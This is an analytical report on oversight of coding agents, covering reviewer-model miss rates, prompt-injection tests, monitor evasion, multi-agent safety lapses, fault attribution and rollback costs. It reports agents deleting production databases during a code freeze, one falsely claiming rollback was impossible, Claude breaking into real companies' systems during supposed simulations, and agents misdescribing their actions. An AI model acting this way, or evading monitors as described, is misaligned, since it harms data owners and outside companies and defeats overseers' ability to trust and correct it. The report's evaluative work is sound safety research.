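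Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, and Apollo tested it again. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That total includes attacks Anthropic had seen, so the attacks Apollo withheld are better evidence. Among these, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version missed 12% of the withheld attacks too, the new one missed a little under 8%. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate on real work, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the reviewer's weak points.

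The third result comes from real sessions in May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from customers who had agreed to such analysis. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode did better at every level of severity.

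Flagged sessions aren't a random sample, though, so the harmful share among them can differ even when the modes are equally dangerous. For example, suppose each mode produces 10 seriously harmful sessions in every 10,000, and the safety systems flag all of them. If those systems flag 160 manual sessions and 420 auto mode sessions in total, the harmful share is 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for auto mode. Auto mode sessions might well attract more flags, since they can run longer and give the systems more to react to. Users also chose their own mode at the time, and those who chose auto mode may have had different habits or tasks. The result is consistent with the claim that auto mode prevents harm, but it can't show how much harm it prevents.

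In the last test, commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried 72 attack scenarios using planted instructions, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running auto mode. If the attempts were independent, this would put the true success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But ten runs of the same scenario are far from independent. An attack succeeded in none of the 72 scenarios, which is compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 4% of such scenarios.

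It is also hard to credit the reviewer with this result, because the attacks rarely worked without it. With neither auto mode nor approval prompts, they succeeded against the same Claude models only 0.09% of the time. OpenAI's reviewer had a bigger effect in the test. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a cut of about 70%. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, which left out some of the protections in both companies' products, and Anthropic notes that OpenAI had since updated Auto-review. The attacks had been tuned to an older Claude model, so the test can't show how well the newer ones would resist an attacker who adapts to them.

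### OpenAI's figures

When OpenAI released Auto-review in April, Trębacz and colleagues reported that it denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach and 99.3% of synthetic cases of planted instructions. They did not give the number of cases, so readers cannot calculate confidence intervals for these figures.

The 99.3% covers three kinds of attack: running hostile code, stealing secrets and uploading data. In a footnote, Trębacz and colleagues report that the score drops to 90.2% when the test includes destructive deletions and data tampering, which raises the miss rate from 0.7% to 9.8%. They explain that the reviewer mostly allowed these extra cases because it judged the harm not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. If so, some of the misses are disagreements about how serious harm must be before an action is blocked. Auto-review also scored 96.1% on MonitoringBench, but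 that test only required it to reject one action in a bad run.

When employees had approved a real request to leave the sandbox, Auto-review also approved it 99.1% of the time, which implies a false-alarm rate of 0.9%. Some of its refusals may have been right, since employees can approve dangerous requests.

This rate is higher than auto mode's 0.4%, but a larger share of refusals can still be correct, because the sandbox has already filtered out most harmless actions. In OpenAI's snapshot, only 720 of 10,000 actions reached the reviewer. Suppose again that 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, and that every dangerous action has to leave the sandbox. Then 1 reviewed action in 720 is dangerous, and about one refusal in eight is correct, compared with one in fifty for auto mode.

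### Independent tests

The highest miss rates come from researchers outside both companies. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks from AmPermBench, a benchmark in which agents cancel jobs, restart services and delete files or branches. Each task has a hidden list of what the agent may change. The reviewers approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions in Claude Code (54%), 78 of 84 in Codex (93%) and 28 of 35 in Qwen Code (80%).

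The reviewers also blocked 37%, 10% and 31% of the permitted actions. The two error rates add up to 91% for Claude Code, 103% for Codex and 111% for Qwen Code, compared with about 100% for a reviewer that blocks actions at random. On these tasks, the reviewers were in the same position as someone picking out the 12 mistaken refunds from names and amounts alone.

Most of the misses happened because the reviewer lacked information. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments but doesn't say whose. The hidden answer permits deleting only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool's output.

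Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and component the task covered, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

| Reviewer | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
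| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both error rates fell, which a stricter reviewer can't achieve on its own. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the extra sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended as they should rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex.

It is debatable how far these results count against the reviewers. Yan points out that AmPermBench's requests are deliberately ambiguous, and a reviewer can hardly enforce a rule it hasn't been given. But Anthropic instructs its own reviewer to treat whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. By that standard, a vague request to delete files is a reason to refuse, and the 13 approvals in Claude Code are errors.

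The added sentences also make the reviewers look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers used the hidden answers to write those sentences. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) warns that when a prompt states the scope, a test measures text matching instead of judgement about limits. Users who write their own limits will leave things out, just as nobody at the subscription company thought to mention gift subscriptions.

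The counts are also small, and the reviewers' results vary between passes. Claude Code's reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three passes.

Switching to a stronger model didn't reliably help. Codex missed 82 of 84 dangerous actions, up from 77, and Qwen Code missed 26 of 35, up from 25. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model declined to answer in the second pass, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no answer. In a separate set of tasks, this raised the number of permitted actions it blocked from 23 to 134 of 224.

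The experiment also tested whether a reviewer should read the results of tool calls, a design choice on which Anthropic and OpenAI differ. In a common set-up with nine models, adding the results to the original requests made little difference: reviewers missed 58% of dangerous actions without them and 62% with them. When the request stated its scope, adding the results cut misses from 9% to 2%. This helped most when a command identified a job only by number, because only an earlier result showed who owned the job.

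Some dangers don't show up in the command or the conversation. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a routine clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because its effect depends on a file that the command refers to. They compared six existing approval systems on 682 tasks in which doing what the user asked can cause harm. Between 14.8% and 21.2% of the tasks ended in harm.

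Their own system, Caper, first runs each command in a sandbox, shows a reviewer what the command changed, and undoes the changes if the reviewer objects. With Caper, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm. In a second set of tasks, the danger was inside a tool that the user had asked for, and 7.8% ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with the existing systems. Each task in the second set also had a harmless version with the same request and command, and Caper blocked only 1% of these harmless versions.

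Auto mode was one of the six systems, but Wu, Chen and colleagues ran it with an OpenAI model as the reviewer and a Chinese model as the agent, so the result reflects auto mode's rules and structure more than the product customers use. They also built the second set of tasks themselves. Caper can't undo an email or a payment, so it disables the network during the trial run.

### Shared blind spots and unreviewed actions

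A reviewer may share the blind spots of an agent from the same company, and Qwen Code uses the same model as both agent and reviewer. OpenAI and Anthropic try to make the reviewer's judgement more independent by giving it a narrower job than the agent's and, in auto mode, by withholding the agent's arguments for its actions.

Yang and colleagues' results partly support the companies. The nine models in the common set-up came from different developers, and all of them missed at least 29% of the out-of-scope actions under the original requests. All of them improved when the request stated its scope. In these tasks, adding a sentence to the request would have helped more than switching to a competitor's model as the reviewer. However, the benchmark doesn't include deceptive agents, and shared blind spots would matter most when agents are deceptive.

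A model reviewer can also miss a dangerous action because nobody gives it the relevant transcripts. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real companies' systems during security tests that it had been told were simulations. Anthropic had found these incidents with a model-run search of about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search had left out a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff discovered the set in August while assembling records for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

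The published miss rates have a similar gap, because they cover only the actions that reach the reviewer. If u is the share of dangerous actions that never reach it, and m is its miss rate on the rest, then

overall miss rate = u + (1 − u) × m

If 20% of dangerous actions bypass a reviewer and it misses 10% of the rest, 28% are missed overall. Neither company has published an estimate of the share that bypasses its reviewer. Codex's reviewer doesn't check actions that stay inside the sandbox, and Claude Code's skips ordinary edits in the project folder. Yang and colleagues report that in the AmPermBench team's earlier stress test of Claude Code's auto mode, many of the actions that changed something never went to the reviewer.

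The companies answer that unreviewed actions can do only limited damage. A programmer can restore a project file from its history, and the sandbox keeps the agent away from most other things. This answer is good for a deleted file but weaker for a flaw that the agent writes into a program, because the program may later run outside a sandbox.

### Reviewers in teams of agents

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that adding more reviewers often fails to catch what one reviewer misses. They asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. The test data made it impossible to do both, so the models had to choose between safety and cost.

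A team of one manager and eight programmers favoured saving money much more than a single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was on average 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with two weaker models. But capability didn't predict the gap across both tasks. In the second, a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

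Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each programmer a dedicated reviewer, having the programmers review one another, and having the manager review everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The transcripts suggest that the gap persisted because each agent took care of its own part and left the overall result to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to discover that it would harm patients, and to fix the problem once they had discovered it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, though the link was weaker for the recommender.

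The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for overall safety, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

The reviewers in this study checked finished work, so the results aren't miss rates for auto mode or Auto-review. But a permission reviewer has an even narrower job, since it judges one action at a time. The study used only Claude models, and Anthropic funded it through its fellows programme.

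### Who checks the makers' tests

Most of the favourable figures come from companies that sell the product they tested. *Overeager Coding Agents* objects that such tests cover one agent on a closed set of cases. Apollo and Trajectory Labs are outside firms and both kept test material from Anthropic, but Anthropic commissioned their work and published the results in the announcement that auto mode would become the default.

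Willison prefers auto mode to constant prompts, but he pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He asked for more independent confirmation of the results on planted instructions, the danger that worries him most. When an Anthropic employee joked that the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta", after Willison's warning, he replied that he would love to believe it, but described a kind of attack that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop. Yang and colleagues' study doesn't settle whether auto mode can stop planted instructions, because it measured misses only on honest but ambiguous requests.

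METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, has examined Anthropic's system for monitoring agents inside the company, which is wider than auto mode. One of its researchers spent weeks there acting as a misbehaving model. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the researcher got past the existing monitors with modest effort, but METR judged that current models would find this very hard.

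In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

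The review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that it redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed.

If the risk is low because today's agents have limited capability, current miss rates may not hold for stronger ones. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are already weakening.

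## Can a reviewer find the faulty step in time to undo it?

People and reviewer models both let some dangerous actions through, so a company needs a way to repair the damage. In the refund run, that means tracing 12 mistaken payments back to the query in step 2 and recovering the money. Researchers have made more progress on finding faults in short runs than in long ones. Some actions are also harder to undo than others. For example, recalling an email is harder than restoring a file.

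### What counts as the faulty step

A failed run usually contains several mistakes, and most research looks for the one that decided the outcome. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave this "decisive error" an exact definition. Let τ be a failed run, and let τ(t) be the same run with step t corrected, the earlier steps unchanged, and the later steps adjusted to follow correctly. Let Z be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds. Then

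decisive error = the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(t)) = 0

In the refund run, the decisive error is at step 2. Correcting the query there prevents all 12 mistaken refunds, while correcting step 59 prevents only the one to customer 4471.

The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failures by teams of agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the decisive error in each, or 27 minutes per failure, although the runs averaged only 22 steps. Each expert was unsure about 15–30% of their labels before the group discussed them. The best results from AI models in 2025 were only 53.5% accuracy in naming the responsible agent and 14.2% in naming the exact step.

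### Better results on short runs than on long ones

As of October 2026, the best exact-step score on Who&When was 52.7%, reported in *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). In its method, a model maps which steps relied on earlier ones, marks suspicious steps and follows their effects through the run. In one case, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent overlooked a film in it at step 16, and the wrong count appeared at step 19. Using the map, the model identified step 16, which experts had also labelled as the error. The same model scored only 17.9% when it read each trace once and named a step, so much of the improvement comes from the method.

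Other researchers have built tests with longer runs. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, labelled 1,140 failures in coding, travel planning and other tasks. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, labelled 400 customer-service failures and 86 coding failures. Scores on the long runs are much lower:

| Failed runs | Average length | Best exact-step score |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 184 runs (Deng and colleagues) | 22 steps | 52.7% |
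| Customer service, 400 runs (Qi and colleagues) | 29 steps | 52.8% |
| Coding, 86 runs (Qi and colleagues) | 120 steps | 24.4% |
| LongRCA, 1,140 runs (Zhang, Feng and colleagues) | 156 steps | 24.1% |

Deng and colleagues also scored 80.3% on 300 runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. The benchmark's makers inserted one error into each successful run and kept the runs that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). The faulty step is therefore known for certain, but it is probably easier to find than an error that arose naturally. The benchmark's runs are also short, averaging 7.5 steps.

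Using more computation to analyse a run doesn't reliably help reviewers find the faulty step. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) describes a method that used about 22,000 tokens (word fragments) per run and found the exact step in 21.8% of the LongRCA runs. Checking each run one step at a time with the same model used 950,000 tokens and found it in 7.6%.

Long runs are hard to review partly because they contain many mistakes. Qi and colleagues counted 381 in a sample of 50 failed runs, and the agents later repaired 62% of those that weren't decisive. A reviewer who stops at the first mistake may therefore blame something harmless. Reviewers can also stop too late, because the consequences of an error often look worse than the error itself. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a plausible but wrong argument in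 a tool call, which sets off error messages and failed retries. A method that scores each step separately may blame the last retry.

People also disagree about which step was faulty. When two annotators independently labelled the same LongRCA run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time and were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. Experts settled these disagreements before the labels were final, but a score of 24% partly reflects how unclear the question is. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) adds that a method can score well just by exploiting where the labelled steps tend to fall.

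Wang and colleagues found that the median fault occurs 18% of the way through a run, but these benchmarks also give reason to doubt that faults usually occur so early. In LongRCA, the median run has 145 steps and the median fault is 48 steps before the end, roughly two-thirds of the way through. Qi and colleagues also found many faults in the middle or later, which they attribute to agents gathering information before making important decisions. For such tasks, a check near the start would catch fewer faults than Wang and colleagues' figure suggests.

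An approximate answer can still be useful. The best method on LongRCA came within five steps of the fault 37.4% of the time, and in those cases a person would need to read 11 steps instead of 156. Qi and colleagues also gave agents a diagnosis of their failed attempts and let them try again. Average success rose from 78% to 89% with their method, and to 87% with a simple request for a diagnosis. However, retrying a test task does not undo any damage caused by the first attempt.

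### Knowing that something went wrong

All of these benchmarks start with a run known to have failed, but the subscription company didn't know its run had failed until customer 4471 replied to her email.

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could tell failed runs from successful ones. Each method's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. While runs were still in progress, the methods scored between 0.53 and 0.82 on coding tasks and between 0.54 and 0.65 on customer-service tasks. With the complete trace, the best scores were 0.85 on coding and 0.67 on customer service.

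Waiting for the full record therefore helped very little with customer service. A service agent can act on a misreading of the rules without causing an error message, as the refund agent did.

### People reading traces

In the preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues, people missed errors in 5 of 40 trials. In three of those five, they missed the error because they expected the agent to correct it later.

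The agents' descriptions of their actions were also unreliable. The most common agent error in the study was describing one action and performing another. In one travel booking, the activity list gave 4 July as the start date while the screenshot showed 9 July selected, so a reviewer who read only the list would have missed the error.

Better displays help people find information, but may not help them judge it. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight participants took an average of 90 seconds to answer questions about traces using the paper's interface, compared with 145 seconds using an ordinary dashboard. These participants knew what to look for. In the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people had to decide whether an agent had done its task correctly, and they missed errors and felt overwhelmed by long traces. A redesigned display made them more confident,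 especially when they were wrong.

Many participants in those studies did the task themselves to check the answer, and several said they wouldn't do that in everyday life. Developers also seem to avoid such thorough checks at work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described using spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full reviews.

An agent can act faster than a careful reviewer can read. The experts in Who&When took 27 minutes per failure, while the refund agent could make all 283 calls in under ten minutes.

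### What summaries gain and hide

A summary can make a long trace manageable for models as well as people. When Qi and colleagues replaced their summaries of distant steps with a truncated trace, accuracy fell from 52.8% to 20.0% on customer-service runs and from 24.4% to 15.1% on coding runs. Their method keeps three versions of every step, from a rough outline to the original details, and accepts a suspected error only if the model can quote both the mistake and the instruction or fact it contradicts.

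A summary is riskier when the reviewer can't see the original text. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* found that grouping steps into summaries reduced clutter but could hide errors in how the agent carried out those steps. *When Agents Act Unwatched* adds that the agent under review may also write the explanation and confidence statement that justify its work.

The refund agent might report "Refunded 140 customers who were charged twice." The agent has no reason to doubt this, but it presents the result of a faulty match as fact. A more useful summary would be "Matched charges by customer, amount and day (step 2), then refunded all 140 matches (steps 3–142)", with a link to the query. The harness should take the actions from its own record, so that a wrong date in the agent's description doesn't end up in the summary.

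### Four ways to undo an action

Once a reviewer has found the fault, the company has to repair what followed from it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the information an agent has from the changes it has made. The harness can always delete recent steps from the agent's prompt, but this doesn't reverse their effects. If the company returned the prompt to step 58 and did nothing else, the agent would refund customer 4471 again.

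**Snapshots** save the state of a system so that someone can restore it later. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that takes snapshots of both the agent's local files and remote data, such as a database, between tool calls, so that a rollback returns both to the same moment. *Parallax* (2026) recommends saving the state before every destructive action. Saving only what has changed since the last snapshot reduces the storage needed.

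Restoring a snapshot can itself do damage. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) warns that putting back an old copy of a file can erase a colleague's later work. If the subscription company restored its whole database to the morning of the refund run, it would lose every order placed since, so it should restore only the deleted working table.

**Version control**, which programmers use for code, keeps a history of changes to a set of files. A programmer can reverse one change and keep the later ones, though someone has to resolve any conflict if later work edited the same lines. Version control protects only the files that people have added to it.

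**Staged changes** wait before they take effect, like refunds and emails held in an overnight queue. The delay has to be longer than the time it takes to find a fault. Someone also has to check for faults during the delay, because customers can't report an incorrect refund before they receive it.

**Compensating actions** counteract effects that can't simply be erased. Database engineers use them in the saga pattern, which divides a long operation into smaller ones and pairs each with a compensating action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies this to agents. It classifies actions beforehand as fully, partly or not compensable, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group. It also notes that undoing one agent's work may require coordination with other agents that have acted since.

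In the refund run, the company would need a combination of these methods:

| Effect | Repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted working table | Restore that table from a snapshot | Nothing, if the snapshot includes the table |
| 12 mistaken refunds | Ask the customers to return the money, or charge them again with their consent | Some may refuse or have closed the account |
| 12 mistaken apologies | Send a correction | The customers have read a false statement about their bill |

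The record has to let the company reverse only the 12 mistaken refunds. Reversing all 140 would take money from 128 customers it really had charged twice.

Few published designs include a way to undo an agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in 27 of the 435 works it surveyed, and even fewer had one that could undo an effect outside the agent's own system. *When Agents Act Unwatched* audited 63 papers, manuals and similar documents and found clear descriptions of monitoring traces in 37 and of recovery in 2. Companies may have recovery tools they haven't described, but researchers seem to have paid far more attention to recording actions than to reversing them.

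### What nobody can undo

None of these methods makes a recipient forget a message or recovers every copy of leaked data. *Can You Undo It?* points out that the readers of a deleted public post may still remember it. Harm to outsiders can also continue after the company has corrected its own records. For example, someone who missed a flight because an agent cancelled the booking gains little if the company restores it the next day.

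An undo button could mislead people if it doesn't show which effects it can't reverse. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a preview that lists what a rollback will restore and marks the effects it can't reverse. For the refund run, the preview would mark all 140 emails as irreversible.

Irreversible actions made up only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's study, but they can account for most of the risk. If every call is equally likely to be a mistake, and an irreversible mistake does 124 times as much harm as a reversible one, irreversible calls account for half of the expected harm. If it does 1,000 times as much, they account for 89%.

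A long run is also likely to include at least one irreversible action. If 0.8% of calls were irreversible and spread at random, a run of 283 calls would have about a 90% chance of containing one. In practice, irreversible calls cluster in certain tasks. Whether a deletion can be undone also depends on how good the company's backups are.

### Harm in seconds, detection in minutes or months

In two well-known cases of deleted data, the owners noticed quickly, and recovery depended on whether a copy had survived.

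In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database during a freeze on changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin found out while still working with the agent, which admitted the deletion when he questioned it. The agent also told him a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and it restored the data.

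In April 2026, Jer Crane, founder of the car-rental software company PocketOS, reported that a coding agent had taken nine seconds to delete the company's production database and the backups stored with it. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. The company's newest backup elsewhere was three months old, but its hosting provider, Railway, later recovered the data. Even a review within 30 minutes, OpenAI's target for serious cases, would have started too late to stop the deletion.

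People took longer to notice when agents left their test environments. Anthropic discovered the four break-ins that happened during its security tests only when it went back through stored transcripts, which contained evidence nobody had looked at. Such a company can close the route the agent used and replace any exposed passwords, but it can't undo a break-in at another company by restoring a snapshot.

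## What oversight costs and what delegation is worth

The risk of irreversible harm is a reason to check an agent's work before it takes effect, but checking also takes work. The value of delegating a task is the work it saves, minus the effort of checking and the expected loss from mistakes.

Suppose an employee would need three minutes per customer to make the 140 refunds by hand. At $30 an hour, that is seven hours of work, or $210. Let p be the probability that the run contains a fault like the gift subscriptions, which costs $480. Delegating the run is then worth, in dollars:

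- 210 − 480p with no check
- 163 − 480p if the manager approves all 283 calls at 20 seconds each and doesn't notice the fault
- 200 − 67p if the manager spends 20 minutes opening 20 accounts before any payment, which finds the fault about 86% of the time

Without a check, delegation loses money once p, the probability of the fault, exceeds 44%. If the manager approves every call, that limit falls to 34%, because the approvals take $47 of the manager's time and prevent nothing. With the 20-minute check, delegation is worth at least $133 even if the fault is certain.

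### What an organisation pays for

The largest burden of oversight is usually the attention it takes. Under manual approval, 720 of the 10,000 agent actions in OpenAI's snapshot would have interrupted a person. Answering them would take three hours at an assumed 15 seconds each. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment took about 33 seconds with the most effective prompt, and at that speed all 720 would take more than six and a half hours. With Auto-review, the reviewer model refused 7 requests and only 3 reached a person, which would take 45 seconds at 15 seconds each. Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot illustrative, and its proportions depend on the sandbox settings and the kind of work.

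Counting only reading time also leaves out how prompts disrupt the person's other work. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers took 10–15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing bugs, and 30–60 minutes during architecture or security work. At those rates, three interruptions could take up half an hour or more. These recovery times can't apply to each of the 720 prompts, because someone who answers prompts all morning has no other work to return to.

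People also lose time while the agent works. Pu, Cai and colleagues interviewed 12 daily users of agents at a large technology company (*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, 2026). Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, which sometimes worked but often felt like a waste of time. Eleven switched to another task, and seven turned to their phones or social media, sometimes for longer than they intended. The researchers then built a side chat that points out the agent's decisions while it is still running. In a trial with 16 people, the chat helped them notice gaps in their instructions but increased their mental workload.

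Reviewer models cost much less than human reviewers. Fifteen seconds of a developer's time costs 25 cents at $60 an hour. In their tests of Caper, which tries out each command in a sandbox, Wu, Chen and colleagues paid about 0.13 cents per review, and they estimated that auto mode's reviewer would cost at most 0.9 cents on the same model. Caper's reviewer still cost about two and a half times as much as the agent it reviewed, partly because the agent ran on an inexpensive model. The median review took 3.2 seconds, so 720 reviews would delay the agent by about 38 minutes, though nobody has to attend to them.

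Reviewing work can take less computing than doing it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's code-reviewing model could catch a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computing used to write the code. The reviewing model did less well on code written by a model than on code written by people, especially when it had little computing available.

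Reading the records of what agents do costs much more than storing them. Caper's raw record of a command had a median size of 62.5 kilobytes, so 10,000 of them would take up about 625 megabytes. At an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing them would cost about a cent a month.

Rules take time to write and maintain. In an hour, a person could answer 240 prompts at 15 seconds each. If a narrow rule could safely remove a third of the 720 requests in the snapshot, it would save the hour spent writing it within 10,000 actions. The time saved per hour of writing is greater when one administrator writes the rule for a whole team.

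### A comparison based on the snapshot

The snapshot can show roughly when human review is worth its cost. The comparison below adds the cost of review to the expected loss from a dangerous action:

expected total = cost of review + number of dangerous actions × miss rate × loss from each

It rests on these assumptions:

- One of the 10,000 actions is dangerous, and it is among the 720 that leave the sandbox.
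- A developer's time costs $60 an hour, and each ordinary prompt takes 15 seconds.
- A person who answers all 720 prompts misses 86% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did.
- The reviewer model misses 10%, close to Auto-review's result on synthetic overreach, and costs one cent per action. Three requests still go to a person.
- In the combined design, a fixed rule also sends ten actions of the most serious kinds to a person, who spends five minutes on each. When the model misses the dangerous action, there is a 50% chance that the rule covers it and, if so, a 75% chance that the person recognises it.

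| Design | Cost of review | Chance the dangerous action goes through | Total if the loss is $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | 100% | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Person answers all 720 prompts | $180 | 86% | $266 | $1,040 | $8,780 | $86,180 |
| Reviewer model | $8 | 10% | $18 | $108 | $1,008 | $10,008 |
| Reviewer model, and a person examines ten actions | $58 | 6.25% | $64 | $120 | $683 | $6,308 |

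The ten careful reviews cost $50 and reduce the chance of harm by 3.75 percentage points, so they pay for themselves when the loss would exceed about $1,300. The reviewer model alone is the better choice for a scratch file or a test server, but for a live database the careful reviews are well worth the 50 minutes they take.

That threshold depends heavily on whether the reviewer catches what the model missed. If a careful reviewer did no better than Anthropic's testers, who refused about 5% of the dangerous commands that auto mode let through, the threshold would rise to $20,000. If only one action in 100,000 is dangerous, it is ten times higher than the original threshold. Interruptions alone would raise it to $4,000 if the reviewer needed ten minutes to recover from each of the ten reviews. A company can avoid most of these interruptions by reviewing requests in batches, as long as the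 agent has other work in the meantime.

A reviewer could instead spend the same 50 minutes reading the record afterwards. If the reviewer is equally good at spotting the fault but the company can recover only half the loss by then, the threshold doubles to about $2,700. Reviewing afterwards may still be better if holding up the agent is expensive.

Having a person answer all 720 prompts is worse than using the reviewer model at every size of loss, because the person costs more and misses more. This result depends on the testers' miss rate, which may be too high for people protecting their own work. Someone who missed only 5% across all 720 prompts would be worth the extra expense for losses above roughly $3,400, but people are unlikely to stay that attentive through three hours of 15-second decisions.

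The table leaves out the work lost when a reviewer rejects a harmless action. It also treats the loss as a known amount of money, which is reasonable for a mistaken refund but much harder to justify for a leaked customer list. A company that could not survive a $10 million loss should also spend more on preventing it than this kind of average would justify.

### From more code to finished software

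The benefits of delegation are also hard to measure. Anthropic reports that auto mode adopters on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. But it doesn't say whether it adjusted for who chose auto mode, and people who already produced more code may have been more likely to try it.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. Even before they started using AI tools, early adopters produced nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than their colleagues. The study therefore compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and used colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to account for company-wide trends.

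The company reached its goal after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In their main estimate, the researchers attribute a 1.46-fold increase to each developer's own adoption and use of AI. The rest came from changes that affected everyone at once, some of which may also have been due to AI. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

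Review didn't grow as fast as the code. The number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them rose by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mainly by relying on software:

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human-written review comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

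Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to merge after their first human review, after adjustment for size and author. They didn't need more rounds of revision, which suggests they spent the extra time waiting.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. The automated reviewers could have worked well, the human reviews they replaced could have been catching little, or the problems may not have surfaced yet. He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain. Their results are strong evidence that agents can raise output under favourable conditions, here a company with unlimited AI budgets, but much weaker evidence that the company can safely reduce human review.

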